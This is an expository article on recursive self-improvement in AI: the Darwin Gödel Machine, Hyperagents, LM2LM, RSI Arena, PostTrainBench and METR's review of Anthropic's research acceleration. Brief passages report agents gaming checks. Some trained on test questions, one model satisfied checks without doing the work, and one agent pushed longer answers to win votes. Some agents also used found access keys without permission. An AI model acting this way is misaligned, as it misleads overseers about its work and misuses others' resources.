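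Writing the scoring function can be the hardest part. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people who used AlphaEvolve for mathematics, found that experts spent many months working out what to ask for. They often discovered a missing constraint only when AlphaEvolve produced a solution that scored well but wasn't what they wanted. The mathematicians Terence Tao and Javier Gómez Serrano suggested many of the problems in the original AlphaEvolve paper and advised on how to formulate them.

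AlphaEvolve's search procedure was mostly fixed too, but the language model could suggest changes to its own instructions, which AlphaEvolve kept in a separate archive and evolved alongside the programs. Turning this off made the matrix results worse. This is a small step towards recursion because the instructions are part of the improver, but people wrote the rules for evolving them.

### From proving a change to testing it

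In 2003, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that could rewrite any part of itself. It has a description of its own code and hardware, a goal, and a procedure that searches for mathematical proofs. It makes a change only after proving that doing so immediately would serve the goal better than continuing to search. It therefore needs no trial runs, and if its assumptions are true, no change it makes should be expected to make it worse at reaching its goal.

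Schlak (2026) points out in *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?* that such proofs are extremely hard to construct. For example, a new tool for running tests may help an AI agent that uses one language model and hinder an agent that uses another, and no known theory of language models would let anyone prove in advance which will happen.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with an experiment. Their system, the DGM, started with a simple coding agent powered by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The agent could run commands and edit files, but only by overwriting a whole file at a time. A round of the DGM then worked as follows:

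1. The DGM picked a parent from its archive of agents.
2. Another model, OpenAI's o1, read the record of a task that the parent had failed and proposed one general improvement.
3. The parent made this change to its own code, which produced a new agent.
4. The new agent attempted 10 programming tasks. If it could still edit code, it joined the archive and attempted 50 more. The most promising agents attempted another 140.

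The probability of picking an agent as a parent was proportional to

w = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

Here α is the share of tasks the agent solved and *n* is the number of its working children. An agent that solves 50 percent of tasks and has four children gets a weight of 0.10. One that solves 30 percent and has no children gets 0.12, so the DGM is slightly more likely to try the weaker agent next.

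After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0 percent of the repair tasks from SWE-bench Verified, compared with 20.0 percent for the original. In a separate run on Polyglot, a test in several programming languages, o3-mini attempted the tasks, and the score on the full test rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. The DGM had learned to view files by line, replace short passages, and have a model choose the best of several attempts at a task. Two of the changes that led to the best SWE-bench agent lowered the score, so a search that rejected every such change would have missed this route.

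Some of the improvement carried over to a different benchmark and a different model. The agent from the SWE-bench run scored 28.9 percent on Polyglot, twice the original agent's score, although the DGM never used Polyglot to select it. With the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it scored 59.5 percent on SWE-bench, compared with 19.0 percent for the original agent. But when either Claude model replaced o3-mini, the agent from the Polyglot run beat the original by only about 1 point on Polyglot. Its changes may have mostly made up for o3-mini's weaknesses.

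The transfer between tests also makes it unlikely that the DGM's gains were luck. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) calculate in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* that a loop testing 99 useless changes with noisy scores would still accept about four of them and report a gain of about 2.5 standard deviations. With 200 tasks and a success rate of 20 percent, that is about 7 percentage points, far short of the 30 that the DGM gained on SWE-bench.

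The DGM also sometimes satisfied a check without doing the work, according to *The State of Recursive Self-Improvement*, an overview from June 2026.

### What the archive contributed

Zhang, Hu and colleagues compared the DGM with three reduced versions, each over 80 rounds. The Polyglot scores in the table come from 50 tasks, so they differ from the full-test scores above.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
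|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full DGM | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The original agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| The best agent so far is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The latest working agent is always the parent (no archive) | 23.0% | 14.0% |

Removing the archive almost eliminated the gains, but that version had to build on the latest agent even when the last change had made it worse, so it was easy to beat. A version that always builds on the best agent is a fairer baseline for judging exploration. The full DGM beat that version by 10.3 points on SWE-bench and 8 points on Polyglot, so being able to return to weaker agents probably helped.

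These differences are less certain than they look, partly because the versions had the same number of rounds but different budgets. A run of the full DGM on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, while a run without self-modification or without the archive cost about $10,000. The full DGM cost more because its better agents were more expensive to run and it produced more working agents to test. More money might not have helped the version without self-modification much, since its progress had already slowed. Zhang, Hu and colleagues report repeat runs only for the full DGM on Polyglot, where it averaged 40.7 percent over three runs with a standard deviation of 2.3 points.

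Later systems make more use of the archive. The DGM bases each change on one agent's attempt at one task, and uses the rest of the archive only to choose a parent. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) also shows the agent how other agents did on other tasks, so it can compare what worked. *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026) describes Group-Evolving Agents as combining changes from different branches. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) tries to remove the expensive benchmark runs. It makes several changes to the same parent, inspects the code and merges the compatible ones, without using task scores to decide what to keep. That would make each round much cheaper, but it brings back the problem of a model judging its own work.

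### Does a better coding agent make better changes to itself?

Modifying an agent's code is a programming task, so a better programmer should be better at it. Sakana AI concludes on its project page, *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, that higher scores on coding tests mean the DGM has also become better at improving itself. If so, the DGM would be recursive in a way that AlphaZero was not.

Two results support this. SWE-bench scores were 11 points higher when improved agents made the changes than when the original agent made every change. In the full DGM, 51.3 percent of the new agents could still edit code, compared with 32.5 percent when the original agent made every change. Over 80 rounds, that is about 41 working agents instead of 26. The improved agents apparently broke their own code less often.

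But neither result isolates how good an agent is at making changes, because the agents being changed also differ. Chen, Zhu and Zheng give an example with two systems, A and B, that both score zero. Any improver raises A's score by 0.1 and B's by 0.8, because B's problem is easier to fix. If an early improver works on A and a later one on B, the later one looks far better although the two are equally good. An improver can also get better without producing larger gains, because fewer easy problems are left to fix.

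As a remedy, they propose what they call a swap test, which is the matched comparison of improvers from the first section. For the DGM, the original agent and the final one would each spend, say, $10,000 on improving the same agent.

*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), by a team that includes two of the DGM's developers, comes closer to such a test. The team points out that the DGM could not change the step that decides what to improve, in which o1 reads the failed attempts and follows instructions written by people. They put the part that solves tasks and the part that makes changes into one program, and let the system edit both. They then held the improver fixed, let it produce up to 50 new agents and measured how much better the best one was than the starting agent.

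The task was to grade solutions to mathematical olympiad problems, which none of the improvers had worked on before. The original improver and those from earlier DGM runs produced almost no gain. Improvers from earlier hyperagent runs, which had worked on reviewing papers and training simulated robots, produced a large gain. They had acquired general practices such as keeping notes and tracking performance. The starting agents in this comparison also came from the earlier runs, but a further experiment indicated that nearly all of the benefit came from the improver.

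This is better evidence for a recursive effect than the DGM's own comparisons, but the task may have exaggerated the effect. The original agent scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format, a problem like that of the easily fixed system B. An improver that had learned to fix formatting elsewhere could raise the score a lot quickly. The DGM was also tested here on a task far from programming, so its result doesn't rule out that it got better at improving coding agents.

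In programming, making the improver editable brought no visible advantage. Hyperagents raised the score on the full Polyglot test from 8.4 to 26.7 percent, while the DGM had raised it from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. On paper review and robot training, hyperagents scored 0.710 and 0.372, compared with 0.590 and 0.348 for a DGM whose instructions people had rewritten for those tasks, but these differences were not statistically significant. Hyperagents seem to have replaced some of the human work of adapting the improver, but they did not clearly outperform the DGM that people had adapted. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues say that their results don't establish self-accelerating improvement. The language model's weights, the evaluation and, in the main experiments, the method for choosing parents all stayed fixed.

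In the DGM, too, the model's weights, the evaluation and the rules for the archive never changed. Its developers left retraining the model for future work, and the experiments with LM2LM and RSI Arena address that. In Schlak's article, Zitong Yang, who wrote a doctoral thesis on self-improving AI, says people still decide which part of the code an AI should improve.

The Huxley-Gödel Machine, a successor to the DGM, estimates how well an agent's descendants will do instead of relying only on the agent's own score. Liu and colleagues report that an agent's score and its descendants' performance can differ, so the best programmer in the archive won't necessarily produce the best descendants. This is further evidence against equating coding skill with skill at self-improvement, and it helps to explain why always picking the highest scorer did worse than the DGM's more varied choice.

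Few researchers have directly tested whether their systems become better at making improvements. Chen, Zhu and Zheng examined 90 studies that call their own systems recursively self-improving. Of the 26 that claim a better improver, 23 report some related comparison, but only 4 compare an earlier and a later improver from identical starting points with the same budget. Only 22 percent of the 90 studies properly evaluate at least two runs of the whole loop. An AI system first classified the studies and made a fair number of mistakes, but a person independently checked the comparisons between improvers. In a random sample classified by a person, the share with repeated runs was 14 percent.

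## AI agents that train language models: LM2LM and RSI Arena

The Darwin Gödel Machine rewrote the code around a language model but did not change the model. When an AI agent trains a language model, each round produces a new model, and no one can tell how good it is by reading its code. Someone has to run the training and measure the result, which is expensive, or let people use the model and ask what they think of it, which is slow.

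### Karpathy's autoresearch

The simplest version of this loop uses short training runs. In March 2026, Andrej Karpathy released autoresearch, in which a coding agent works on about 630 lines of Python that train a small language model. The agent edits the code, trains a model for exactly five minutes and checks the validation loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text it hasn't trained on. If the loss has fallen, the agent keeps the edit. The human works only on the agent's instructions, according to Karpathy's announcement (quoted in Garry's List, *Karpathy Just Turned One GPU Into a Research Lab*).

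In two days, the agent ran 700 experiments and found 20 changes that helped. A change that helps in a five-minute run may not help in a longer one, so Karpathy also tried all 20 on a larger model, which then trained 11 percent faster. *‘The Karpathy Loop’* (Kahn, 2026) reports the objection that this is AutoML, the automated tuning that AI laboratories have used for years. Karpathy replied that the older methods were far weaker, because a language model can write any code, look things up and learn from earlier experiments.

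Autoresearch isn't recursive, because the model it tunes is much smaller than the one that runs the agent. The agent's weights also stay the same, so after 700 experiments it can choose the next one better only by reading its records.

### LM2LM: predicting the result of a training run

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, set out to train the skill of choosing experiments. Their method, LM2LM, uses one model as a proposer. It reads a description of a small language model, the usual recipe for training it and the results of up to eight earlier experiments. It then proposes a change, for example to how quickly the weight updates shrink towards the end of training. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, turns the proposal into code. If the usual recipe gives a validation loss of *b* and the changed one gives ℓ, the gain is

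g = b − ℓ

This gain could serve directly as the reward for reinforcement learning, but the cost would be enormous. Training a model with 486 million weights on 8 billion tokens takes about 45 hours on one B200, a recent Nvidia chip. A typical RL run might have 100 updates, with 32 research situations per update and 8 proposals for each:

100 × 32 × 8 = 25,600 training runs

25,600 × 45 = 1,152,000 GPU-hours

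At $14.21 per GPU-hour, that comes to over $16 million, about 80 times the rental cost of DeepSeek's R1-Zero run.

LM2LM therefore replaces most of the training runs with predictions. The predictor is GPT-6 Sol, another OpenAI model, and its weights never change. It predicts the gain from a proposed change to the usual recipe. Its prompt contains the task, the usual recipe and its measured loss, the proposed change, and a list of real experiments with their results. The list started with 100 experiments.

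Each prediction cost less than four cents, while a real experiment cost about $200 on average. Lin and colleagues spent $40,050 on feedback. About $39,200 of that went to computing time, which left less than $900 for predictions on roughly 25,000 proposals.

A proposer that only chased high predictions might keep suggesting the same change. LM2LM first divides each predicted gain by a measure of how much results vary on that task and limits it to between −6 and 6. A proposal that repeats an earlier experiment then scores below every valid new proposal in its group of eight, and one that nobody could implement gets −6. The remaining proposals receive

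R = r + 0.3 · σ · d

Here *r* is the scaled prediction and σ is the standard deviation of the predictions in the group. The number *d* is a standardised version of 1/n, where *n* is the number of proposals in the group that try the same kind of change, so *d* is high for unusual proposals.

Suppose six of the eight proposals alter the learning-rate schedule, one alters the attention mechanism and one alters the loss function. The two unusual proposals each gain about 0.52σ, and the other six each lose about 0.17σ. An unusual proposal can therefore outscore a slightly more promising common one. Unlike R-Zero's penalty for repetition, this bonus depends on what a proposal would change.

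### Why the predictor needs fresh experiments

The predictor can be over-optimised in the same way as InstructGPT's reward model, because RL finds the proposals that the predictor overrates. To limit this, Lin and colleagues paused training after steps 16, 40 and 64. Each time, they ran 31 to 38 of the proposals that the predictor rated highest and added the results to its list, which brought the total to 200 real runs.

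The predictor overrated some changes, such as one to the number of tokens that NanoChat, a small model Karpathy designed, processes before each weight update. The first 100 experiments did not include this change, and the predictor gave it a score of around +1, although its real score was about −1.5. In a version of LM2LM without fresh experiments, the share of NanoChat proposals that included the change rose from 30 to 79 percent by step 64. In the full version, the first batch of fresh experiments included it seven times, and it made the model worse in five of them. Its share of proposals then fell to 8 percent.

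Lin and colleagues also checked how often the predictor correctly ranked two proposals for the same situation, where guessing would be right half the time. Without fresh experiments, its accuracy fell from 72 percent at step 16 to 37 percent at step 128, so by then the model in training was learning from a signal worse than random. With fresh experiments, accuracy was still 61 percent at step 128. When the researchers scored these same proposals using only the original 100 experiments, accuracy was 44 percent, which confirms that the new results improved the predictor's accuracy.

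### Gains on new training tasks

Lin and colleagues used LM2LM to train Qwen3.8-27B, a model with 27 billion weights, on 40 tasks. They then tested it in 78 research situations from 10 other tasks. The model made four proposals in each situation, and they tested each proposal with a real training run. Some tasks involved ordinary language models, and others involved diffusion language models, which fill in hidden tokens in stages instead of writing from left to right. The table shows the average gain, in thousandths of a bit per byte for ordinary models and hundredths of a nat per token for diffusion models. Both units measure prediction error.

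| Proposer | Ordinary models | Diffusion models |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B before training | −7.94 | −4.18 |
| Qwen3.8-27B with 300 past results in its prompt | 4.04 | 4.03 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 6.51 | 1.98 |
| GPT-6 Sol with 300 past results in its prompt | 6.15 | 4.94 |
| Qwen3.8-27B after LM2LM | 17.06 | 7.10 |

The average LM2LM proposal lowered the loss by 1.28 percent for ordinary models and 2.15 percent for diffusion models, compared with 0.47 and 0.60 percent for GPT-6 Sol. The whole process, including the RL training, cost $56,100, slightly less than the $60,000 cost of the 300 past results.

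LM2LM's lead over GPT-6 Sol was less consistent than the averages suggest. On ordinary models, LM2LM beat GPT-6 Sol in only 57 percent of situations, and beat GPT-6 Sol with past results in 52 percent. Much of its lead came from one family of models, Qwen3, where it gained 67.6 and GPT-6 Sol gained 20.2. Without that family, LM2LM's average was 4.4 and the best alternative's was 3.1. On NanoChat, LM2LM's average proposal made the model slightly worse, and no method found more than a tiny improvement. Lin and colleagues think this is because NanoChat had little room for improvement.

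When the researchers removed every Qwen3 experiment from training and from the predictor's list, LM2LM still gained 53.7 on Qwen3, while the best alternative gained 21.6. The Qwen3 result therefore probably doesn't come from memorizing which changes suit that model family.

Fresh experiments improved the final result less than the collapse in the predictor's accuracy might suggest. A version that started with 200 randomly chosen experiments and added none later reached 14.8 on ordinary models, compared with 17.1 for the full method. Fresh experiments would probably matter more in longer training. Adding randomly chosen proposals instead of the highest-rated ones gave only 10.8, so the choice of experiments also matters.

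The models in the test tasks had only 115 to 486 million weights, and a recipe that helps at this size may not help a model a thousand times larger. Proposals could also alter only the settings covered by a library of possible changes that people had compiled, with 40 entries for ordinary models. They couldn't alter the training data or the size of the model. LM2LM learned to choose well from this library, one experiment at a time, but Lin and colleagues didn't test it on a long research project.

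### From a named test to a general assistant

A low validation loss doesn't mean that people will find a model useful. Turning a base model into an assistant takes further training, called post-training, such as the training on demonstrations and rankings that produced InstructGPT. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could do post-training by themselves. Each agent had 10 hours on one H100 chip to improve a small base model on a single test, which the agent knew in advance.

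In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 tried to train a model on 203,000 programming examples and ran out of time after nearly six hours. It then cut the data to 20,000 examples, fixed a missing file and finished with a model that solved 37.3 percent of the programming problems, up from zero.

Across four base models and seven tests, the best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 23.2 percent. The untouched base models averaged 7.5 percent, and their developers' own assistants averaged 51.1 percent. The conference version of *PostTrainBench* gives a higher score for the best agent, 27.9 percent. Showing the base models a few worked examples was enough to raise their score to 18.1 percent, so part of the agents' gain may have come from teaching the models what an answer should look like.

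The agents did best on narrow targets. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Google's Gemma 3 4B to score 89 percent on a test of calling software functions, compared with 67 percent for Google's own assistant, which also had to be good at many other tasks. Some agents cheated by training on the test questions or downloading a finished assistant. Others found access keys for paid AI services and, without permission, used them to generate training data.

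### RSI Arena: six days to build an assistant

*RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a broader goal and far more computing time. It told ten agents to train the strongest model they could, without naming any test. The agents ran on models from ten companies, including GPT-6 Astra, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Each agent started from the same Nvidia base model, with 30 billion weights, and had six days, 1,000 GPU-hours and $300 for its own model calls. Two agents joined late. People kept the shared cluster of 64 GPUs running but didn't choose any training data or write any training code.

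All ten agents produced a working assistant. They trained their models on public collections of instructions and answers, and six then used DPO or a similar method. The agents spent much of their time on engineering problems. The base model had never learned the marker that ends an answer, so every agent had to teach its model to stop. GLM-5.3 spent seven hours on memory errors before writing its own training program, which ran about seven times faster. One of Kimi K3's jobs waited nearly 31 hours in the queue.

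To compare results across tests, Huang and colleagues measured how far each model had moved from the base model towards Nvidia's own assistant:

progress = 100 · (score − base score) / (Nvidia score − base score)

On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the base model scored 14.6 and Nvidia's assistant scored 66.0. The model that GPT-6 Astra trained scored 46.0, which is 61 percent of the way from the base model's score to the assistant's. On MMLU-Pro it reached 116 percent, higher than the assistant's score. Its median over 12 tests was 76 percent, the best of the ten, and the lowest median was 32 percent. Nvidia's assistant answered without its reasoning mode, so it was not at its best.

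Using more computing time didn't lead to better results. Gemini 3.8 Flash stopped after 12 hours and 19 GPU-hours because its model had answered 59 of 60 questions correctly on a test the agent had put together itself. That model had closed 41 percent of the gap on the official tests. An agent can't tell from such an easy test that its model could still improve. GPT-6 Astra twice retrained from the base model after finding test questions in its data. The researchers searched all the agents' data and found no training on test sets.

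### What people preferred

Huang and colleagues also let people compare the models at a conference and online. A visitor asked a question, saw answers from two anonymous models and voted for the better one, a tie or "both are bad". The longer answer won 72 percent of the votes that picked a winner between answers of different lengths. It won 57 percent when the lengths were close and 81 percent when it was more than 6.7 times as long as the other.

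A longer answer may deserve to win because it is more complete, but voters may also reward length for its own sake. The researchers therefore added a correction for style to the Bradley–Terry model, the formula behind InstructGPT's reward model:

P(A beats B) = σ(ln 10 · (r_A − r_B) + γ · z)

The numbers in *z* measure how the two answers differ in length, lists, headers and bold text, and γ contains the weight of each difference, which the researchers estimated from the votes. The ratings *r* then describe how often each model would win if the answers had the same style. On the reported scale, a model that leads another by 100 points would win 64 percent of the votes.

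With this correction, the model that GPT-6 Astra trained was level with Nvidia's assistant, with 1,095 points to 1,094. Without it, Nvidia's assistant led by 21 points.

Models that did better on the tests generally got higher human ratings, with a rank correlation of 0.72 (1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship). But some individual tests predicted the ratings poorly. The model that Muse Spark 1.3 trained had the best score on the 2026 AIME mathematics contest, 66.7 percent, yet people ranked it eighth of ten. Its long hidden reasoning sometimes used up the space for the answer.

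### Three more days with the votes

Each agent then received between 213 and 276 of these comparisons, all involving its own model, and had three more days and 500 GPU-hours to improve that model. People compared the new models in a second round of voting, which again included Nvidia's unchanged assistant. The table shows each model's style-corrected rating relative to that assistant. The last column shows the score on StrongREJECT, a test of how much useful help a model gives with harmful requests, where lower is safer.

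| Agent | Rating relative to Nvidia's assistant | Median answer length in tokens | Harmful help |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | +1 → +7 | 519 → 305 | 1.2 → 0.6 |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | −92 → −24 | 342 → 460 | 2.6 → 24.5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | −207 → −35 | 61 → 508 | 12.2 → 1.2 |
| Grok 4.7 | −56 → −46 | 454 → 401 | 34.4 → 32.9 |
| GLM-5.3 | −70 → −61 | 523 → 414 | 1.2 → 1.7 |
| Step 5 Preview | −160 → −62 | 326 → 322 | 0.0 → 0.0 |
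| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −113 → −68 | 358 → 382 | 43.6 → 36.2 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | −69 → −83 | 335 → 322 | 1.2 → 0.3 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | −156 → −96 | 269 → 375 | 31.4 → 24.3 |
| Kimi K3 | −112 → −125 | 394 → 468 | 1.0 → 1.2 |

Eight of the ten models gained on Nvidia's assistant, and the median gain was 28 points. The DeepSeek agent's model gained the most, and its typical answer became eight times as long. Another agent concluded that length was "the only lever" on votes and pushed its model towards longer answers. But length can't explain every gain, since the Step agent's model rose by 98 points while its answers stayed the same length.

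The "eight of ten" result is weaker evidence than it may seem, because all ten comparisons depend on one assistant's rating. The 95 percent interval for that assistant's first rating ran from 990 to 1,200, so an error of 30 points would be unsurprising, and it would change every model's gain by the same amount. The DeepSeek agent's result is better supported because its model also rose from last to third among the ten.

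It is also unclear how much the votes helped, since no agent had the extra three days without them. The MiniMax agent's model gained 68 points, although the agent didn't train it on the votes. Each agent also ran only once.

Test scores barely reflected these improvements. The median change in progress was 2 points, though the best model rose from 76 to 87 percent. The correlation between test results and human ratings fell to 0.30, and the correlation between the changes in the two was −0.19. With only ten models, neither correlation is distinguishable from zero. Part of the mismatch came from formatting. The MiniMax agent's model fell 18 points on the tests, mostly because it stopped writing answers in a form the scoring programs could read.

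The agents' instructions didn't mention safety, and three of the first-round models scored higher for harmful help than the base model's 16.9. After the second round, the harmfulness score of the MiniMax agent's model rose from 2.6 to 24.5. On BBQ, a test of whether models rely on social stereotypes, the MiMo agent's model fell from 84.7 to 56.5 percent. Other models became safer, so training on votes doesn't always make a model more harmful. But an agent told only to improve quality may not notice when safety gets worse.

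### Cheap predictions and human votes

Both projects had little real feedback. LM2LM had 200 training runs, and RSI Arena had about 1,300 accepted votes in each round. LM2LM could use so few runs for thousands of proposals because validation loss has a definite value. If the predictor is wrong about a change, one training run is usually enough to show it. In RSI Arena, more votes would reduce the noise in people's ratings, but they wouldn't remove a preference for long answers. The correction for style helps only with the four features the researchers included.

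The votes still revealed problems that the tests had missed and that a low validation loss wouldn't have ruled out. In the first round, the DeepSeek agent's model improved about as much on the tests as the MiMo and Gemini agents' models, but people ranked it last, and a fifth of its answers were shorter than 150 characters. The votes also alerted the agents to needless refusals and repetition.

The obvious next step is to predict votes the way LM2LM predicts training runs. One agent in RSI Arena tried something similar, using a reward model to choose between versions of its assistant. By the agent's own measurement, the reward model agreed with people's votes about as often as a rule that always picks the longer answer. Optimising against it would mostly have produced longer answers, though a better predictor may well be possible.

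Neither project closes the loop. LM2LM does improve part of the improver, whose job includes choosing experiments. But the experiments improved only small models, and nobody applied the results to Qwen3.8-27B, to the predictor or to the model that wrote the code. In RSI Arena, the agents trained separate, weaker models while their own weights stayed the same. The best of these models solved only 28 percent of the problems on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, so it would probably be a poor replacement for GPT-6 Astra as a researcher.

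To close the loop, an agent would have to improve a model at least as capable as the one it runs on, and the new model would have to take over the research. Researchers could then compare the old and new models with a swap test, by having each train an assistant. The comparison could be fairly cheap, since all of RSI Arena would have cost about $47,000 at cloud prices. Producing a better successor to a frontier model costs far more, so for now only the companies that build such models can run the full experiment.

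## AI research inside Anthropic: what is automated and what is not

Anthropic uses its Claude models to help build their successors, with people directing the work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides that work into engineering, such as writing code and overseeing training runs, and research, such as choosing experiments and interpreting the results. Claude now writes most of the code and can run a well-specified experiment at least as well as a skilled person, but it is much weaker at deciding what is worth doing.

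### Eight times as much code

As of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from a few percent before the company released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the number of lines, not their quality.

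Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated that if coding agents let a researcher produce eight times as much code, this alone would more than double the researcher's effective output. The calculation relies on standard economic assumptions and on each line being as good and as concise as before. Others at METR disagree with the analysis. The assumption about quality is also doubtful, because many Anthropic staff thought Claude's code was worse than theirs until late 2025 and only about equal by mid-2026.

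Some of the code also goes into work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one type of error a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that the same work would have taken a person four years. The fixes are useful, but they don't shorten the development of the next model by four years.

Anthropic also asked 130 of its research staff how much more they produced with Claude Mythos Preview, then its best model, than they would without any AI. The median answer was four times as much, though the company expects the true figure was somewhat lower. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, asked exactly what the question was and how long people had spent on it. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier staff survey for its small sample, framing and coarse answer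 options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer in that survey as a "no".

An experiment would be better than a survey, but experiments have become hard to run. METR found that experienced programmers took 20 percent longer on their tasks when they used the AI tools of early 2025. It then ran a second trial with newer tools, but Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that the data were unreliable because many programmers refused to take part if it meant working without AI. Those who refused probably included many of the people AI helped most. Shortly before Mythos was announced, an outside estimate in *My picture of the present in AI* put the speed-up in research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic at about 1.6 times.

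### Experiments with a fixed goal

Anthropic asks each model it releases to speed up the same program, which trains a small AI model, while still passing a set of correctness checks. The model rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

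The feedback here is as good as AlphaEvolve's, since a program can measure both correctness and speed. But the speed-up depends on how slow the original code was. AlphaEvolve's gain on a routine Google already used to train Gemini was far smaller. The increase from 3 to 52 shows how quickly Claude has improved at this kind of task, not how much faster Anthropic can train a large model.

A second project left more of the thinking to Claude. Anthropic asked a group of Claude agents whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety that matters because people may have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. The floor was the weak supervisor's own performance. The ceiling was the performance of the strong model after training on correct answers. The score was

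share of gap recovered = (result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

If the floor were 60 percent accuracy and the ceiling 80 percent, a strong model that reached 70 percent under weak supervision would have recovered half the gap. Two human researchers recovered 23 percent of the gap in about a week. The agents recovered 97 percent. They proposed the hypotheses, designed all the experiments and shared their findings with each other.

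The agents spent 800 hours, perhaps ten times as long as the two people, but their computing cost only about $18,000, or $22.50 an hour. The larger caveat is that people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rule, so the agents could test an idea by trying it and checking the score. The result also didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells.

### Choosing the next step

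To measure judgment more directly, Anthropic collected 129 moments from real research sessions when a researcher took a wrong turn, for example while investigating why a training run kept crashing. It showed Claude only the work up to that moment and asked what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, decided whether the model's suggestion or the researcher's was better. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51 percent of these comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64 percent.

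These moments favour the model because Anthropic chose ones where the researcher had made a mistake. The company also ran the test on 127 moments when the researcher had made a strong choice, and the models' suggestions won only about 20 percent of the time. If Mythos Preview won 64 percent of the time when researchers made a mistake and 20 percent when they chose well, researchers would have to make mistakes in more than two thirds of such decisions for the model to do better overall.

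With only 129 moments, the 64 percent is also uncertain by about 8 points either way, and the judge was a Claude model. Even so, the improvement since November is some evidence that research judgment gets better along with other skills. A researcher who can recognise which suggestions to take could already benefit from them. The test doesn't show how easy it is to recognise them, because Anthropic sorted the moments in hindsight.

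### METR's eleven weeks at the company

METR studied whether Anthropic's models are improving faster, which none of these tests measures. The study ran from August 12 to October 29, 2026, with a team equal to about two and a half full-time people. The team interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, computing, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They saw the scores of unreleased models but didn't try the models. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models.

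Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025. The main evidence they could publish was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The table compares the score's growth since October 2025 with its earlier growth.

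| Basis for the estimate | Speed relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 times (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI, other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| AECI with models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | about 2 times, but 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The interval in the first row covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that other assumptions about the difficulty of the test questions produce the wider range in the second row, and that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. METR offered two explanations for why the figure is lower when all developers are included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

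The benchmarks are also running out of hard questions. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem with METR's tests of public models.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration by October 2026, while other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. Taken literally, that guess means progress without AI's help would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before, instead of twice as fast. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to program and now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the largest factor.

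Readers can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR's evaluators found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for the company's scaling policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to verify.

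METR adds that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so it does not necessarily settle the matter. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing between safety and capabilities. METR disclosed that a member of its team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work.

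### Whether Anthropic has crossed its own threshold

The factor of two matters to Anthropic because of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out when the company must take further safety measures. The July 2026 version has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Anthropic meets this threshold if progress is, or will soon be, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and automation is a plausible cause.

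In the public version of an August report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the company's central estimate in the private version was just below 2, and it acknowledged that the true figure might be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the early-warning threshold. By early November, Anthropic was telling prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

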